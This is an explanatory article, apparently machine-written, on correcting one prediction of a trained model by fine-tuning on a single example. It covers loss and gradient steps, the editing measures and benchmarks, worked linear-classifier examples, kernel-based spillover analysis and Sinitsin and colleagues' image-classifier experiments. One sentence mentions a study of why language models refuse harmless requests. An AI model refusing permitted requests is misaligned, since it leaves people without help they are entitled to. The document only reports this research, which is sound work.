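# Correcting a single model prediction by fine-tuning on one example

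## What it means to correct one prediction

Correcting a single prediction by fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on only one input that it gets wrong, paired with the right answer. For example, a language model whose training text ends in 2025 will probably answer "Keir Starmer" when asked "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" That was right until 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced him (Prime Minister's Office, *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister*, 2026; *Andy Burnham's first speech as Prime Minister*, 2026). The model's maintainers now want it to answer "Andy Burnham" without changing its arithmetic, its French or its answers about football.

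In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) asked T5-small, a small language model from Google, who the UK prime minister was. It answered "Theresa May" when they wanted "Boris Johnson". Researchers call the general task model editing, which means changing a trained model so that chosen predictions change and the rest do not. Fine-tuning on one example is the simplest way to attempt it. Whether the correction works, what else it changes and how long it lasts depend heavily on the size and number of updates and on which of the model's parameters they change.

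### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. DistilGPT-2, a very small language model by present standards, has 82 million weights, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. Given a question, a language model calculates a raw score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose only two answers are possible, each a single token, and "Starmer" has a logit of 5 and "Burnham" a logit of 3. Their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the model answers "Starmer".

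The loss measures how badly the prediction misses the wanted answer. Let t be the target input, the one whose prediction is to change, and let a be the wanted answer. The usual loss is −log p(a | t), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a. When "Burnham" has a probability of 0.12, the loss is 2.13. If training pushed the two logits to 3.5 for "Starmer" and 4.5 for "Burnham", the probability of "Burnham" would be 0.73 and the loss 0.31.

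What does the pushing is the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight goes up. A gradient step moves every weight a little way against its entry:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights before the step, θ′ for the weights after it, ∇L(θ) for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. Mitchell and colleagues found that they had to set the learning rate separately for different models, because too large a rate damaged the model's other answers and too small a rate made the correction slow. The rates they chose ranged from one in a million to one in ten thousand.

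Ordinary training repeats the gradient step over an enormous set of examples. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on a much smaller set, and here the set has one example. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure as a loop that takes a step, checks whether the wanted answer now has the highest probability, and stops if it does or if it reaches the step limit. A probability of 0.51 for the wanted answer, "Burnham", against 0.49 for "Starmer" would be enough to stop. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the fine-tuning comparison ran until the loss fell to 0.03, which means a probability of about 97% for the wanted answer. So two people can both report that they "fine-tuned on the example until it worked" and have changed the weights by very different amounts.

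Correcting one prediction is delicate because the model doesn't store its answer about the prime minister separately from its other answers. In a database, a clerk can overwrite one cell without changing the rest. But in most network architectures, as Sinitsin and colleagues point out, the prediction for a single input depends on all the weights, so the weights that produce "Starmer" also help to produce the capital of France. A training step that adjusts them to correct one answer therefore changes weights that the model uses for every question.

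Collateral change is any change in the model's predictions on inputs other than the target and its rephrasings. Fine-tuning on one example changes some of these predictions more than others. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced this effect in a simplified network that stores each fact as a subject vector and an answer token. A gradient step on a new fact also shifted the network's internal state for every old fact with a similar subject vector, and the shift was larger when the vectors were more similar. A correction about the UK government, for example, would therefore probably change the model's predictions about the UK's chancellor more than those about Lionel Messi's football club. In a linear classifier, the size of the change can be calculated exactly.

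Catastrophic forgetting is the extreme case, in which training on new data severely damages a network's existing knowledge and skills. Some of the damage may be temporary. When Palit and colleagues trained a language model only on certain new facts, its recall of one set of old facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on them, and then slowly declined.

### Reliability, generality and locality

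Three measures have become standard for judging a correction. Write f for the model before the correction and f′ for the model after it.

- Reliability: f′(t) = a. The corrected model gives the wanted answer on the target input, so "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" now gets "Andy Burnham".
- Generality: f′(r) = a for every rephrasing r of the target input. "Who is the UK PM?" gets "Andy Burnham" too, although nobody trained the model on that wording.
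- Locality: f′(u) = f(u) for every unrelated input u. "What team does Messi play for?" gets whatever answer it got before.

In practice, researchers make many corrections and report the share of checks that pass. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) defines all three measures this way. *ROSE* (November 2026) still uses the same definitions for models that process images as well as text, where a transformed image can count as a rephrasing. Some papers merge two of the measures. The "edit success" of Mitchell and colleagues averages over the target input and its rephrasings together, so a high figure covers both reliability and generality.

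It is easy to do well on one or two of reliability, generality and locality, but difficult to get all three from the same update. A model that answers "Andy Burnham" to every question is perfectly reliable and general, while an unedited model is perfectly local. The scores also depend on who picked the test questions. "Who is the UK PM?" is close to the original wording, whereas *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) rephrases "Who is the president of Mexico?" as "Who currently leads Mexico?", which drops the name of the office. A method could plausibly pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

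Locality has two definitions. Under the one above, the model's answers to unrelated inputs must stay the same. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, instead require those answers to be right, and they measure this by comparing how many test questions the model gets right before and after the correction. The definitions differ where the original model was wrong. For example, Mitchell and colleagues used a small auxiliary network that reshapes the fine-tuning gradient to change T5-small's answer on the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador. Before the change, the model gave a wrong name for the country's vice president. Afterward, it named López Obrador as vice president too. Accuracy stays the same here because one wrong answer replaced another, but comparing the new answers with the old ones reveals the change.

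There are two usual ways to put a number on unchanged answers. The first takes a control set of unrelated inputs and counts the share whose top answer differs before and after; Sinitsin and colleagues define locality this way for classifiers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole spread of probabilities. For one control input, with p(y) the probability of answer y before the correction and p′(y) the probability after it, the divergence is

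KL = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p′(y) ),

with the sum running over all possible answers. It is zero when the two spreads are identical and grows as they separate. Mitchell and colleagues average it over the control inputs and call an editor local when the average is small.

The share of changed predictions and the KL divergence can disagree. Suppose a control question has two possible answers. If their probabilities go from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.51 and 0.49, the top answer stays the same, so the prediction counts as unchanged, while the KL divergence is about 0.016. If they go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the prediction counts as changed, though the divergence is only 0.0008, a twentieth as large. The share of changed predictions is closer to what a user would notice. The divergence also captures drift that has not yet changed the top answer, which matters if more corrections will follow. However,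 it takes a lot of computation for long answers, because the sum runs over every answer the model could give. For question answering, Mitchell and colleagues approximate it by comparing next-token probabilities along one reference answer.

### What a maintainer can do

The most thorough repair is to add the corrected example to the original training data and train again from scratch. Huang and colleagues rate this above a table of overrides for quality, which makes sense because the model then has to fit the new answer together with all the old ones. But retraining a model with hundreds of billions of weights takes too much computation to be practical for updating one fact, such as who the British prime minister is.

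A lookup table is among the simplest ways to correct a prediction. Before a question reaches the model, a program compares it with a stored list and returns the stored answer if it finds a match. The weights never change, so questions off the list get exactly the answers they got before. But unless someone has added the rewording "Who is the UK PM?" to the list, it also goes to the model, which still answers "Keir Starmer". Sinitsin and colleagues point out the same problem with images, where the table fails on a photograph of the same object from another angle.

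Fine-tuning on the example falls between the two. It needs only the model, the example and ordinary training code, and it may take just a few steps. Its weakness is overfitting. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on one example tends to learn it too narrowly to handle rephrasings correctly, and its predictions on unrelated inputs tend to change as well. In their experiments, replay, which mixes earlier training examples into the update to protect old behaviour, improved locality. Generality still lagged, and replay requires the maintainer to keep the training data.

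A maintainer who fine-tunes must also choose whether to update all the weights, a single layer, or a small set of new weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only new weights. It freezes each trained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA acts as a correction to W. On GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. After training, the maintainer can replace W with W + BA (*BaLoRA*, 2026), and the model runs as fast as it did before.

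A fourth possibility is to compute the edit. Locate-then-edit methods, such as the well-known ROME and MEMIT, pick a layer presumed to hold the fact and solve for a weight change there, whereas fine-tuning reduces the loss step by step. ROME took about two seconds per fact on a single graphics processor for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME, acknowledge that such an edit works in only one direction. In their example, a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and changing both takes two edits. By the same logic, an edit that makes a model answer "Burnham" when asked who is prime minister may not change its answer when asked what office Burnham holds.

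Finally, the maintainer can adapt the model temporarily and leave the stored weights unchanged. Test-time adaptation updates the weights on the input the model is about to answer, and usually discards the update afterwards, so no damage builds up. But it has to compute a new update for the next input, and it usually does so without a label. The question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" doesn't contain the name Burnham, so this option can do little to correct an outdated fact unless someone supplies the answer.

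### ZsRE and CounterFact

To compare methods, researchers need thousands of corrections, each with its own rephrasings and unrelated questions. Two collections supply most of them. One is ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a set of questions about named things that dates from 2017 and that editing researchers later adopted. One record contains the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" with the target answer 1958. Its rephrasing is "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" The awkward wording probably comes from back-translation, which means translating a sentence into another language and back to get a new wording. The record's unrelated question is about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike. Meng and colleagues inserted true answers from ZsRE, while Mitchell and colleagues took theirs from another model's most likely predictions, so those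 answers were plausible but could be false.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact because they thought ZsRE was too easy. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement as the target of the edit. One record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara, which is correct, to Glasgow. They used falsehoods because the model initially gives them a low probability, so a success cannot come from an answer the model was about to give anyway. The record also has two rephrasings, including "Gazi University is headquartered in", and a set of open-ended prompts, such as one about how to get to the headquarters, which test whether the change carries over into free text. The scoring is looser than the definition of reliability above, because the edit counts as a success if "Glasgow" is now more probable than "Ankara", even if a third city is more probable than both.

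CounterFact differs most in its locality test. Its ten control prompts are about other organisations for which the old answer, Ankara, is correct, such as the Turkish Red Crescent and the airline AnadoluJet. Meng and colleagues chose these neighbours because they lie close to the target inside the model, where spillover is most likely. The answer to a random question about an Australian strike will often stay the same even after a crude update. Recent results support this reasoning. In *KLOD* (2026), an editing method designed to protect locality made 3,000 corrections in a row to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open Chinese language model, and scored 78.50 out of 100 for locality on ZsRE but only 29.45 on CounterFact.

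## A linear classifier worked by hand

A linear classifier is about the simplest model in which correcting one prediction can make another wrong. It multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds the results to get a score, then predicts the positive class if the score is above zero and the negative class if it is below. With weights w = (0.5, −0.5), the target input x = (1, 2) gets a score of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the classifier predicts the negative class when the correct label is +1.

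Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(s − 1)², where s is the score. Its gradient is (s − 1)x, which here is −1.5 × (1, 2) = (−1.5, −3). One gradient step with learning rate η therefore gives

w′ = (0.5 + 1.5η, −0.5 + 3η)

and moves the target's score to −0.5 + 7.5η. The score crosses zero at η = 0.067, so any larger rate corrects the prediction in one step. At η = 0.2 the score lands exactly on the label and the loss is zero.

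Above η = 0.2 the step overshoots. The target's prediction is still correct if training stops there, but further steps may not settle, because each one multiplies the error s − 1 by 1 − 5η, where 5 is the squared length of the target, 1² + 2². At η = 0.3 the factor is −0.5, and the scores run 1.75, 0.63, 1.19, converging to 1. At 0.4 the factor is −1, and the score alternates between 2.5 and −0.5. At 0.5 the scores run 3.25, −2.38, 6.06, moving further from 1 each time. A loop like the one Sinitsin and colleagues describe, which stops as soon as the answer is right, would finish after one step at any of these rates, but one that stops only when the loss is small would never finish at 0.4.

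### Three other inputs

Suppose the classifier also correctly labels (1, 1.5) and (0, 0.5) as negative and (2, −1) as positive. The step adds 1.5η × (1, 2) to the weights, so any other input's score changes by 1.5η times its inner product with (1, 2). The inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is 1 + 3 = 4 for (1, 1.5), 1 for (0, 0.5), and 0 for (2, −1).

| Input | Score before | Change relative to the target's | Score when the target reaches 0 | Score when the target reaches 1 | Flips at η = |
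|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the target | −0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.067 |
| (1, 1.5) | −0.25 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.042 |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.25 | 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.167 |
| (2, −1) | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | never |

A learning rate of 0.07, for example, moves the target just past the boundary without flipping the prediction for (0, 0.5), but training until the loss is zero flips it. Any learning rate that corrects the target also flips the prediction for (1, 1.5), because that point's score changes sign before the target's does.

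No choice of the two weights classifies all of these inputs correctly. The target is the sum of the two negative inputs, (1, 1.5) + (0, 0.5) = (1, 2), so its score is the sum of their scores, and two negative numbers can't add up to a positive one. With a constant term added to the score, the weights (0.82, 0.1) and the constant −1 classify all four inputs correctly. Retraining on all four could find such a solution, but gradient steps on the target alone, starting from the old weights and a constant of zero, would not, because they still flip (1, 1.5) before they correct the target.

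### Why the learning rate cancels

The third column of the table doesn't mention the learning rate, and the same is approximately true of much larger models. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, derive the reason in a few lines. Let f(x; θ) be the score that a model with weights θ gives to x, and let L′ be the rate at which the loss changes with the target's score. A gradient step on x changes the weights by −η L′ ∇f(x). If the step is small, the score of any other input x′ changes by approximately the inner product of that weight change with its own gradient:

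f(x′; θ′) − f(x′; θ) ≈ −η L′ K(x′, x), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x).

K is the gradient kernel. It is large when the same weights push both scores in the same direction. Putting x in place of x′ gives the change at the target itself, and dividing one by the other leaves

change at x′ / change at x ≈ K(x′, x) / K(x, x).

Both η and L′ cancel. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the input, so the kernel is the inner product and the rule is exact. It gives 4/5, 1/5 and 0/5.

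The ratio also shows which predictions will flip before the target's. An input moving toward the boundary does so if its score's distance from zero, divided by its ratio, is less than the target's value of 0.5. For (1, 1.5) the result is 0.25/0.8 = 0.31, so it flips before the target. For (0, 0.5) it is 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, so it does not. Even an input similar to the target can keep its label when the target flips, if its score starts far enough from zero.

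The learning rate still decides whether the score overshoots and, with the number of steps, where the correction stops. In a nonlinear model it also decides how much the gradient changes over the step, which is the effect of curvature. The ratio depends on the direction of the update and the choice of weights. If the maintainer trains only the second weight, the kernel keeps only the product of the second entries, and the ratios for the three other inputs become 0.75, 0.25 and −0.5. The score for (2, −1), which did not change when both weights were trained, now falls from 1.5 to 0.75 by the time the target reaches its label. Training only the first weight gives ratios of 1, 0 and 2, so the score for (0, 0.5) stays the same at any learning rate. The optimiser can also change the direction. The first step of Adam, a common method that rescales the gradient weight by weight, moves both weights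 by nearly the same amount, and the ratios become 0.83, 0.17 and 0.33.

### The smallest correction that works

Instead of hunting for a learning rate, one can ask for the smallest change to the weights that gets the target right with something to spare. Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006), in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, solved this problem for linear classifiers. With the label y equal to +1 or −1, they require y times the score to be at least 1, and they call the shortfall the hinge loss, ℓ = max(0, 1 − y w·x). If there is no shortfall, the algorithm leaves the weights alone, which is the passive part. If there is one, it moves to the nearest weights that remove it:

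w′ = w + τ y x, with τ = ℓ / ‖x‖².

Moving the weights at right angles to x doesn't change the score, so the smallest update that works is along x. Adding τ y x to the weights raises y w·x by τ‖x‖². This increase must equal ℓ, so τ = ℓ/‖x‖².

In the example, ℓ is 1.5 and ‖x‖² is 5, so τ is 0.3 and the new weights are (0.8, 0.1). The target's score is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, as required. A gradient step with η = 0.2 reaches the same weights. They are 0.67 from the old weights, whereas changing only the second weight would have meant moving it by 0.75.

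The smallest weight change that gives the target a score of 1 also flips both negative inputs to positive, one of them with a score of only 0.05. Much of the problem comes from requiring a score of 1, a threshold that Crammer and colleagues themselves describe as rather arbitrary. They also warn that one mislabelled example can move the weights far in the wrong direction, and they offer two gentler versions. The first caps τ at a constant C, and the second adds 1/(2C) to the denominator. Setting C = 0.15 in the first version or C = 0.1 in the second gives τ = 0.15. The target then scores 0.25, which is right, and (0, 0.5) stays negative at −0.1. Both versions still misclassify (1, 1.5), because they still move the weights along x. A maintainer who used the algorithm to correct the target and the two negative inputs in turn would never finish, because no pair of weights classifies all three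 correctly.

### Local elasticity

In a linear classifier, a gradient step on one input can change the score of a distant input even more than its own. The input (10, 20) is far from the target, but its inner product with the target is 50, so its score moves ten times as far as the target's. Real networks seem less prone to this. He and Su proposed that neural networks are locally elastic, meaning that a gradient step on one input changes predictions a lot on similar inputs and only a little on dissimilar ones. They measure this by dividing the size of the change at x′ by the size of the change at x, which in the linear example gives the 0.8, 0.2 and 0 in the table.

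They first trained small networks to separate two intertwined curves. For pairs of points on one curve, they compared the distance along the curve with the relative change in prediction. The correlation was −0.97 in the nonlinear network, so the effect of a step faded steadily with distance. It was −0.48 in a linear network of the same size, which has layers but no nonlinear units. On a second shape, made of two folded boxes, the correlations were −0.92 for the nonlinear network and −0.14 for the linear one. The average relative change on the curves was 0.44 for the nonlinear network and 0.68 for the linear one, so overall spillover was moderately higher in the linear network.

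They also tested ResNet-152, an image classifier already trained on a large photograph collection. In one example, a step on a photograph of a tabby cat changed the prediction for a tiger cat by a KL divergence of 0.03 and that for a warplane by 0.002, even though the warplane's pixels were closer to the tabby's. Over 50 tabby cats, the predictions for tiger cats changed significantly more than those for warplanes. However, the average relative change was larger for warplanes (6.6) than for tiger cats (4.4), possibly because a few steps that barely changed the tabby cat's own prediction dominated the average of ratios.

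Why would a nonlinear network be more local? He and Su worked this out for a very wide two-layer network with random weights and ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A step on x changes only the units that are active on x, and x′ feels the change only through units that are active on both. The ratio is therefore approximately

(x·x′ + 1) / (‖x‖² + 1) × the share of the units active on x that are also active on x′.

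The +1 comes from a constant term. For (1, 1.5) the first factor is 5/6. If the two inputs shared only half of their active units, the ratio would be 0.42, and a correction that lifted the target to the boundary would leave (1, 1.5) at −0.04, still on the negative side. In the linear classifier, no learning rate could correct the target without also moving (1, 1.5) across the boundary.

Trained networks may not all keep their corrections local. Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, found that He and Su's measure did a poor job of separating same-class images from other images in ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier. When they used a ratio of KL divergences instead, they clearly saw that spillover within a class stayed fairly constant during training while spillover to other classes declined. But in a network that predicted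 a number rather than a class, the relative change rose early in training and then stayed high. So a well-trained classifier may confine a correction better than a half-trained one, while a well-trained regression network may confine it less well.

### Models with many possible answers

A language model has many logits instead of a single score, so one number can't describe how a step on one input affects another. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break the effect into three factors. If z stands for the logits and a for the wanted answer, one gradient step on x changes the log-probabilities at x′ by

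Δ log p(x′) = −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, a) + O(η² ‖∇z(x)‖²).

G is the model's probabilities on the target minus the wanted probabilities, which are 0 for "Starmer" and 1 for "Burnham". The model gives "Starmer" 0.88 and "Burnham" 0.12, so G is 0.88 for "Starmer" and −0.88 for "Burnham". G shrinks as the model learns the answer, so later steps change the weights less.

K is still the gradient kernel, but it is now a square matrix with one entry for every pair of a logit at x′ and a logit at x. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities at x′. This makes confident predictions harder to change. Suppose a step about the prime minister lowers the logit for "Starmer" by 0.44 on some other question and raises the one for "Burnham" by 0.44. If the model had given each name a probability of 0.5 on that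 question, the probability of "Burnham" would rise to 0.71. If "Burnham" had started at 0.01, the same changes would raise it only to 0.024.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates the formula with handwritten digits. After one deliberately large step on an image of a 4, the model gave more probability to "4" for that image and for a similar-looking image of a 9. Its prediction for an image of a 0 hardly changed. So the step pulls the prediction for a similar input toward the target's label, whether or not that label is right for the input, as happened with (1, 1.5).

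The last term in the formula is the error. It grows with the square of the learning rate and with the square of the size of the logits' gradient at the target, so halving the rate halves the main effect but cuts the error to about a quarter. Ren argues that the error is negligible when the rate is small, the gradient is bounded and the analysis covers one step or a few. The formula fails at large rates. It also fails if someone applies the starting values of A, K and G to a long run of steps, because all three change along the way. It assumes plain gradient steps, without momentum or Adam's rescaling. The calculation is longer for answers of several tokens, because every token in the training answer contributes. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the decomposition to study why language models refuse harmless requests, therefore applies it only to the first token of the response.

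### Many small steps and one large step

In the linear classifier, two steps at a rate of 0.1 give the same weights as one step at 0.15, (0.725, −0.05). Every step adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the weights, so they always move along the same line. The target's final score therefore determines the final score of every other example.

Adding one weight makes the result depend on the step size. The score becomes v × (u·x), with u starting at (0.5, −0.5) and v at 1. This is a two-layer network with a single hidden unit, and it initially makes the same predictions as the linear classifier. The gradient for v depends on u and the gradient for u depends on v, so the kernel changes during training. One step at a rate of about 0.227 takes the target's score to 1 and lowers the score of (2, −1) from 1.5 to 1.24. Reaching the same target score in many tiny steps instead raises the score of (2, −1) from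 1.5 to 1.59.

The two routes even produce changes in opposite directions. While the target's score is negative, its gradient pushes v down, and after the score passes zero, the gradient pushes v up. Small steps follow this reversal, whereas a single large step uses only the initial gradient. The initial kernel ratio, −0.75/5.25, predicts that (2, −1) will end at 1.29, which is close to the result of the single step but wrong for the small ones. So in a network, taking smaller steps doesn't make the initial ratio predict the effects of a correction of a given size more accurately.

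*The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) solves a wider version of this network, with n hidden units and one training example. If λ is the kernel K(x, x) at the start, the theory gives the same learning rate limit as for the linear model, 2/λ. In the worked example λ is 5, so the limit is 0.4, the rate at which the example began to oscillate. Above that limit the network can still converge, unlike a linear model. Its loss rises at first, the kernel shrinks until the learning rate is no longer too large, and training then converges. This works up to about 4/λ in the paper's model and up to roughly 12/λ in the ReLU networks tested. A correction at such a rate may well succeed on the target, but the kernel ratio from before the step is a poor guide to its side effects.

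How far a large pretrained model departs from linear behaviour depends on how far its weights move. According to *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), the kernel stays almost constant for very wide, suitably initialised networks trained at very small learning rates. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, which grows with training time. They keep the gap small by penalising movement away from the original weights, but too strong a penalty stops the model from learning the new task.

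Even when the kernel changes, its rough pattern may last. Ren found that in a digit classifier the kernel's size changed a good deal during training, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) credits Ren and Sutherland with a similar finding for the fine-tuning of language models. But in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) showed in a toy model that one example's influence on another can rise, fall and change sign as the model passes from one stage of learning to the next. A correction of a few steps changes a model far less than a whole training run does, so such reversals are probably rarer there, but one occurred in the network with a single hidden unit during the correction of a single answer.

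## An image classifier corrected in ten steps or fewer

In 2020, Sinitsin and colleagues published an early systematic study of how a few gradient steps on one input change a network's other predictions. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as "plane", "bird" and "truck". The trained network misclassified 6.3% of the 10,000 test images. The researchers then took one test image at a time, assigned it a label, and fine-tuned the network until it predicted that label.

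Their loss differs slightly from the usual one. For an image x and a wanted label a, it is

ℓ(θ) = max log p(y | x) − log p(a | x),

where the maximum runs over all the classes y. Softmax divides every class by the same sum, so the sum cancels and the loss is simply the highest logit minus the wanted label's logit. If the network gives "plane" a logit of 5 and "bird" a logit of 3, and the wanted label is "bird", the loss is 2. The editing procedure takes gradient steps until the loss is zero, which means that the wanted label ranks first. An edit that needs more than ten steps counts as a failure.

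With the usual loss, the gradient on the logits shrinks as the target label becomes more probable. Here it stays constant, lowering the top class's logit and raising the target label's, until the target label ranks first. The procedure then stops rather than continuing to increase the network's confidence.

Sinitsin and colleagues made 1,000 such edits, each starting from the original network, and measured the error rate on the whole test set after each one. They call the average absolute change in the error rate the drawdown. A drawdown of 3.8% means a typical edit raises the error rate from 6.3% to about 10.1%, or about 380 more wrong images. Drawdown measures only the net change in errors, so it understates how much an edit affects other predictions. If an edit makes 50 images wrong and 40 others right, the number of errors rises by only ten.

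### Six optimisers

The researchers compared six ways of taking the steps. For each, they tuned the learning rate and other settings to minimise drawdown while requiring at least 95% of edits to succeed within ten steps. They also tried training different parts of the network and kept the one that gave the lowest drawdown.

| Optimiser | Drawdown | Edits that succeeded | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
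| Plain gradient descent | 3.8% | 98.8% | 3.54 |
| Gradient descent, rate divided by the first gradient's length | 2.81% | 99.1% | 3.91 |
| RProp (sign of the gradient only) | 1.99% | 100% | 2.99 |
| RMSProp (a separate scale for each weight) | 1.77% | 100% | 3.11 |
| Momentum | 2.42% | 96.0% | 5.60 |
| Adam | 19.4% | 100% | 3.86 |

Dividing the learning rate by the length of the first gradient cut the drawdown by about a quarter, even though it does not change the direction of the first step. It probably helps by reducing overshooting. Without this scaling, all 1,000 images share one learning rate, and a rate high enough to correct an image with a short gradient in ten steps will move an image with a long gradient well past the decision boundary.

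RProp and RMSProp also change the direction of the update. Suppose two weights have gradient entries of 10 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent moves the first weight a hundred times as far as the second, while RProp uses only the sign of each entry and moves both by the same amount. RMSProp divides each entry by a running average of its recent size. Since that average starts at the size of the first gradient, the first step is nearly a sign step too. For a given small reduction in the loss, plain gradient descent minimizes the overall length of the weight change, while a sign step minimizes the largest change to any single weight. If the weights with the largest gradients also matter a lot for other images, moving them less should do less damage to the predictions on those images.

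That explanation is plausible but unproven. Sinitsin and colleagues report only that sign-like and per-weight scaling gave more robust updates. Sign steps aren't more local in every model. In the hand-worked linear classifier, Adam's first step, which is nearly a sign step, changed the score of (2, −1), while a plain gradient step did not.

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. In ordinary training this helps because each step uses different examples, and averaging over steps smooths out the differences. Here every step uses the same image, so there are no such differences to smooth out. Sinitsin and colleagues also point out that an edit ends after a few steps, before momentum has accumulated useful information. Momentum gave a lower drawdown than plain gradient descent, but it needed more steps and failed on 4% of the edits.

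Adam combines momentum with RMSProp-style scaling. The researchers made it keep at least a little momentum, because tuning otherwise turned momentum off, which made Adam identical to RMSProp. Its drawdown of 19.4% is odd, since Adam with very little momentum should behave much like RMSProp. The number also doesn't fit the paper's text, which describes Adam as a modest improvement on plain gradient descent. It may be a misprint for 1.94%, so it is weak evidence that Adam is a bad choice for this task.

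### Which layers to train

ResNet-18 has a first convolutional layer, four blocks of layers, and a final layer that produces the logits. The drawdown depended heavily on which blocks the researchers trained.

| Weights trained | Drawdown, plain gradient descent | Drawdown, RMSProp |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3.8% | 2.29% |
| Block 1 (earliest) | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Block 2 | 7.7% | 1.85% |
| Block 3 | 5.3% | 1.77% |
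| Block 4 | 4.76% | 1.99% |

The earliest block is by far the worst one to fine-tune for a correction. Early layers in image classifiers mostly respond to edges, colours and textures, which occur in photographs of every class. The gradient kernel between two unrelated images is therefore probably much larger in block 1 than in block 4, so a step that changes the model's output on one image also changes its output on the other.

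The table also shows that the difference between the optimisers is partly due to which layers were trained, since the 3.8% for plain gradient descent comes from training the whole network and the 1.77% for RMSProp comes from training block 3. Gradient descent gives 3.8% and RMSProp 2.29% when both train the whole network, compared with 5.3% and 1.77% when both train block 3.

Plain gradient descent did best when it could update all the weights, while RMSProp did better when restricted to any one of the last three blocks. This would be expected from how each method distributes a change. RMSProp's sign-like step moves the early weights as far as all the others, even if they contribute little to the correction, so freezing them helps. Plain gradient descent moves each weight only in proportion to its gradient, and freezing most of the network forces a larger change on the rest.

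### Random labels

Sinitsin and colleagues drew each new label at random from the ten classes, whatever the image showed, so most of these edits were not corrections. Since the network classifies 93.7% of test images correctly, 1,000 random edits should on average include about 843 that replace a correct prediction with a wrong one, 50 that replace one wrong prediction with another, and only six that correct a mistake. In the remaining 100 or so, the random label matches the network's existing prediction, and the procedure stops before taking a step.

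This affects the average drawdown in two opposite ways. The 100 empty edits do no damage, so they lower the average. Without them, the 3.8% for plain gradient descent would be about 4.2%. Forced errors are probably harder to make than corrections, which would raise it. When a network mistakes a bird for a plane, "bird" is often its second choice, so a small change is enough. A random label such as "truck" may start with a much lower probability. The researchers also found that most of the damage fell on images from the edited image's original class, so relabelling a correctly classified bird as a truck puts other correctly classified birds at risk.

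To test more realistic edits, Sinitsin and colleagues used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a set of natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that are unusually hard to classify. A pretrained network got fewer than 1% of these right, but the true label was usually among its top 100 choices. The researchers edited the predictions for 1,000 of them, this time to the true labels. In a ResNet-18 that they had trained to imitate the pretrained network, with an extra layer added for the edits, the drawdown was 1.62%, whereas edits to random labels had given 2.80%.

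The pretrained network itself had a drawdown of 4.54% with true labels. Random labels gave 3.89% and 9.18% for two different choices of trainable layers, so true labels did not clearly reduce the drawdown here. It seems that random labels can exaggerate the damage considerably, but correcting a real mistake also lowers accuracy.

### Training a network to be easy to correct

So far the network has had no preparation for being edited. Sinitsin and colleagues also proposed Editable Training, which trains the network in advance so that later edits do little damage. At each training step, they take a batch of ordinary examples, pick an image, give it a random label, and run the editing procedure on it for up to ten steps. They then adjust the original weights to reduce a loss with three parts:

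L = L_base + c_edit L_edit + c_loc L_loc

L_base is the ordinary classification loss. L_edit is the amount by which the wanted label still trails the top label after the edit, or zero if the edit succeeded. L_loc is the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after the edit, averaged over other images. The two constants weight L_edit and L_loc.

This works because the edited weights are a function of the original ones. After one step they are θ − η∇ℓ(θ), which an ordinary training program can differentiate. The program can therefore calculate how a small change in the original weights would affect the damage done by a later edit.

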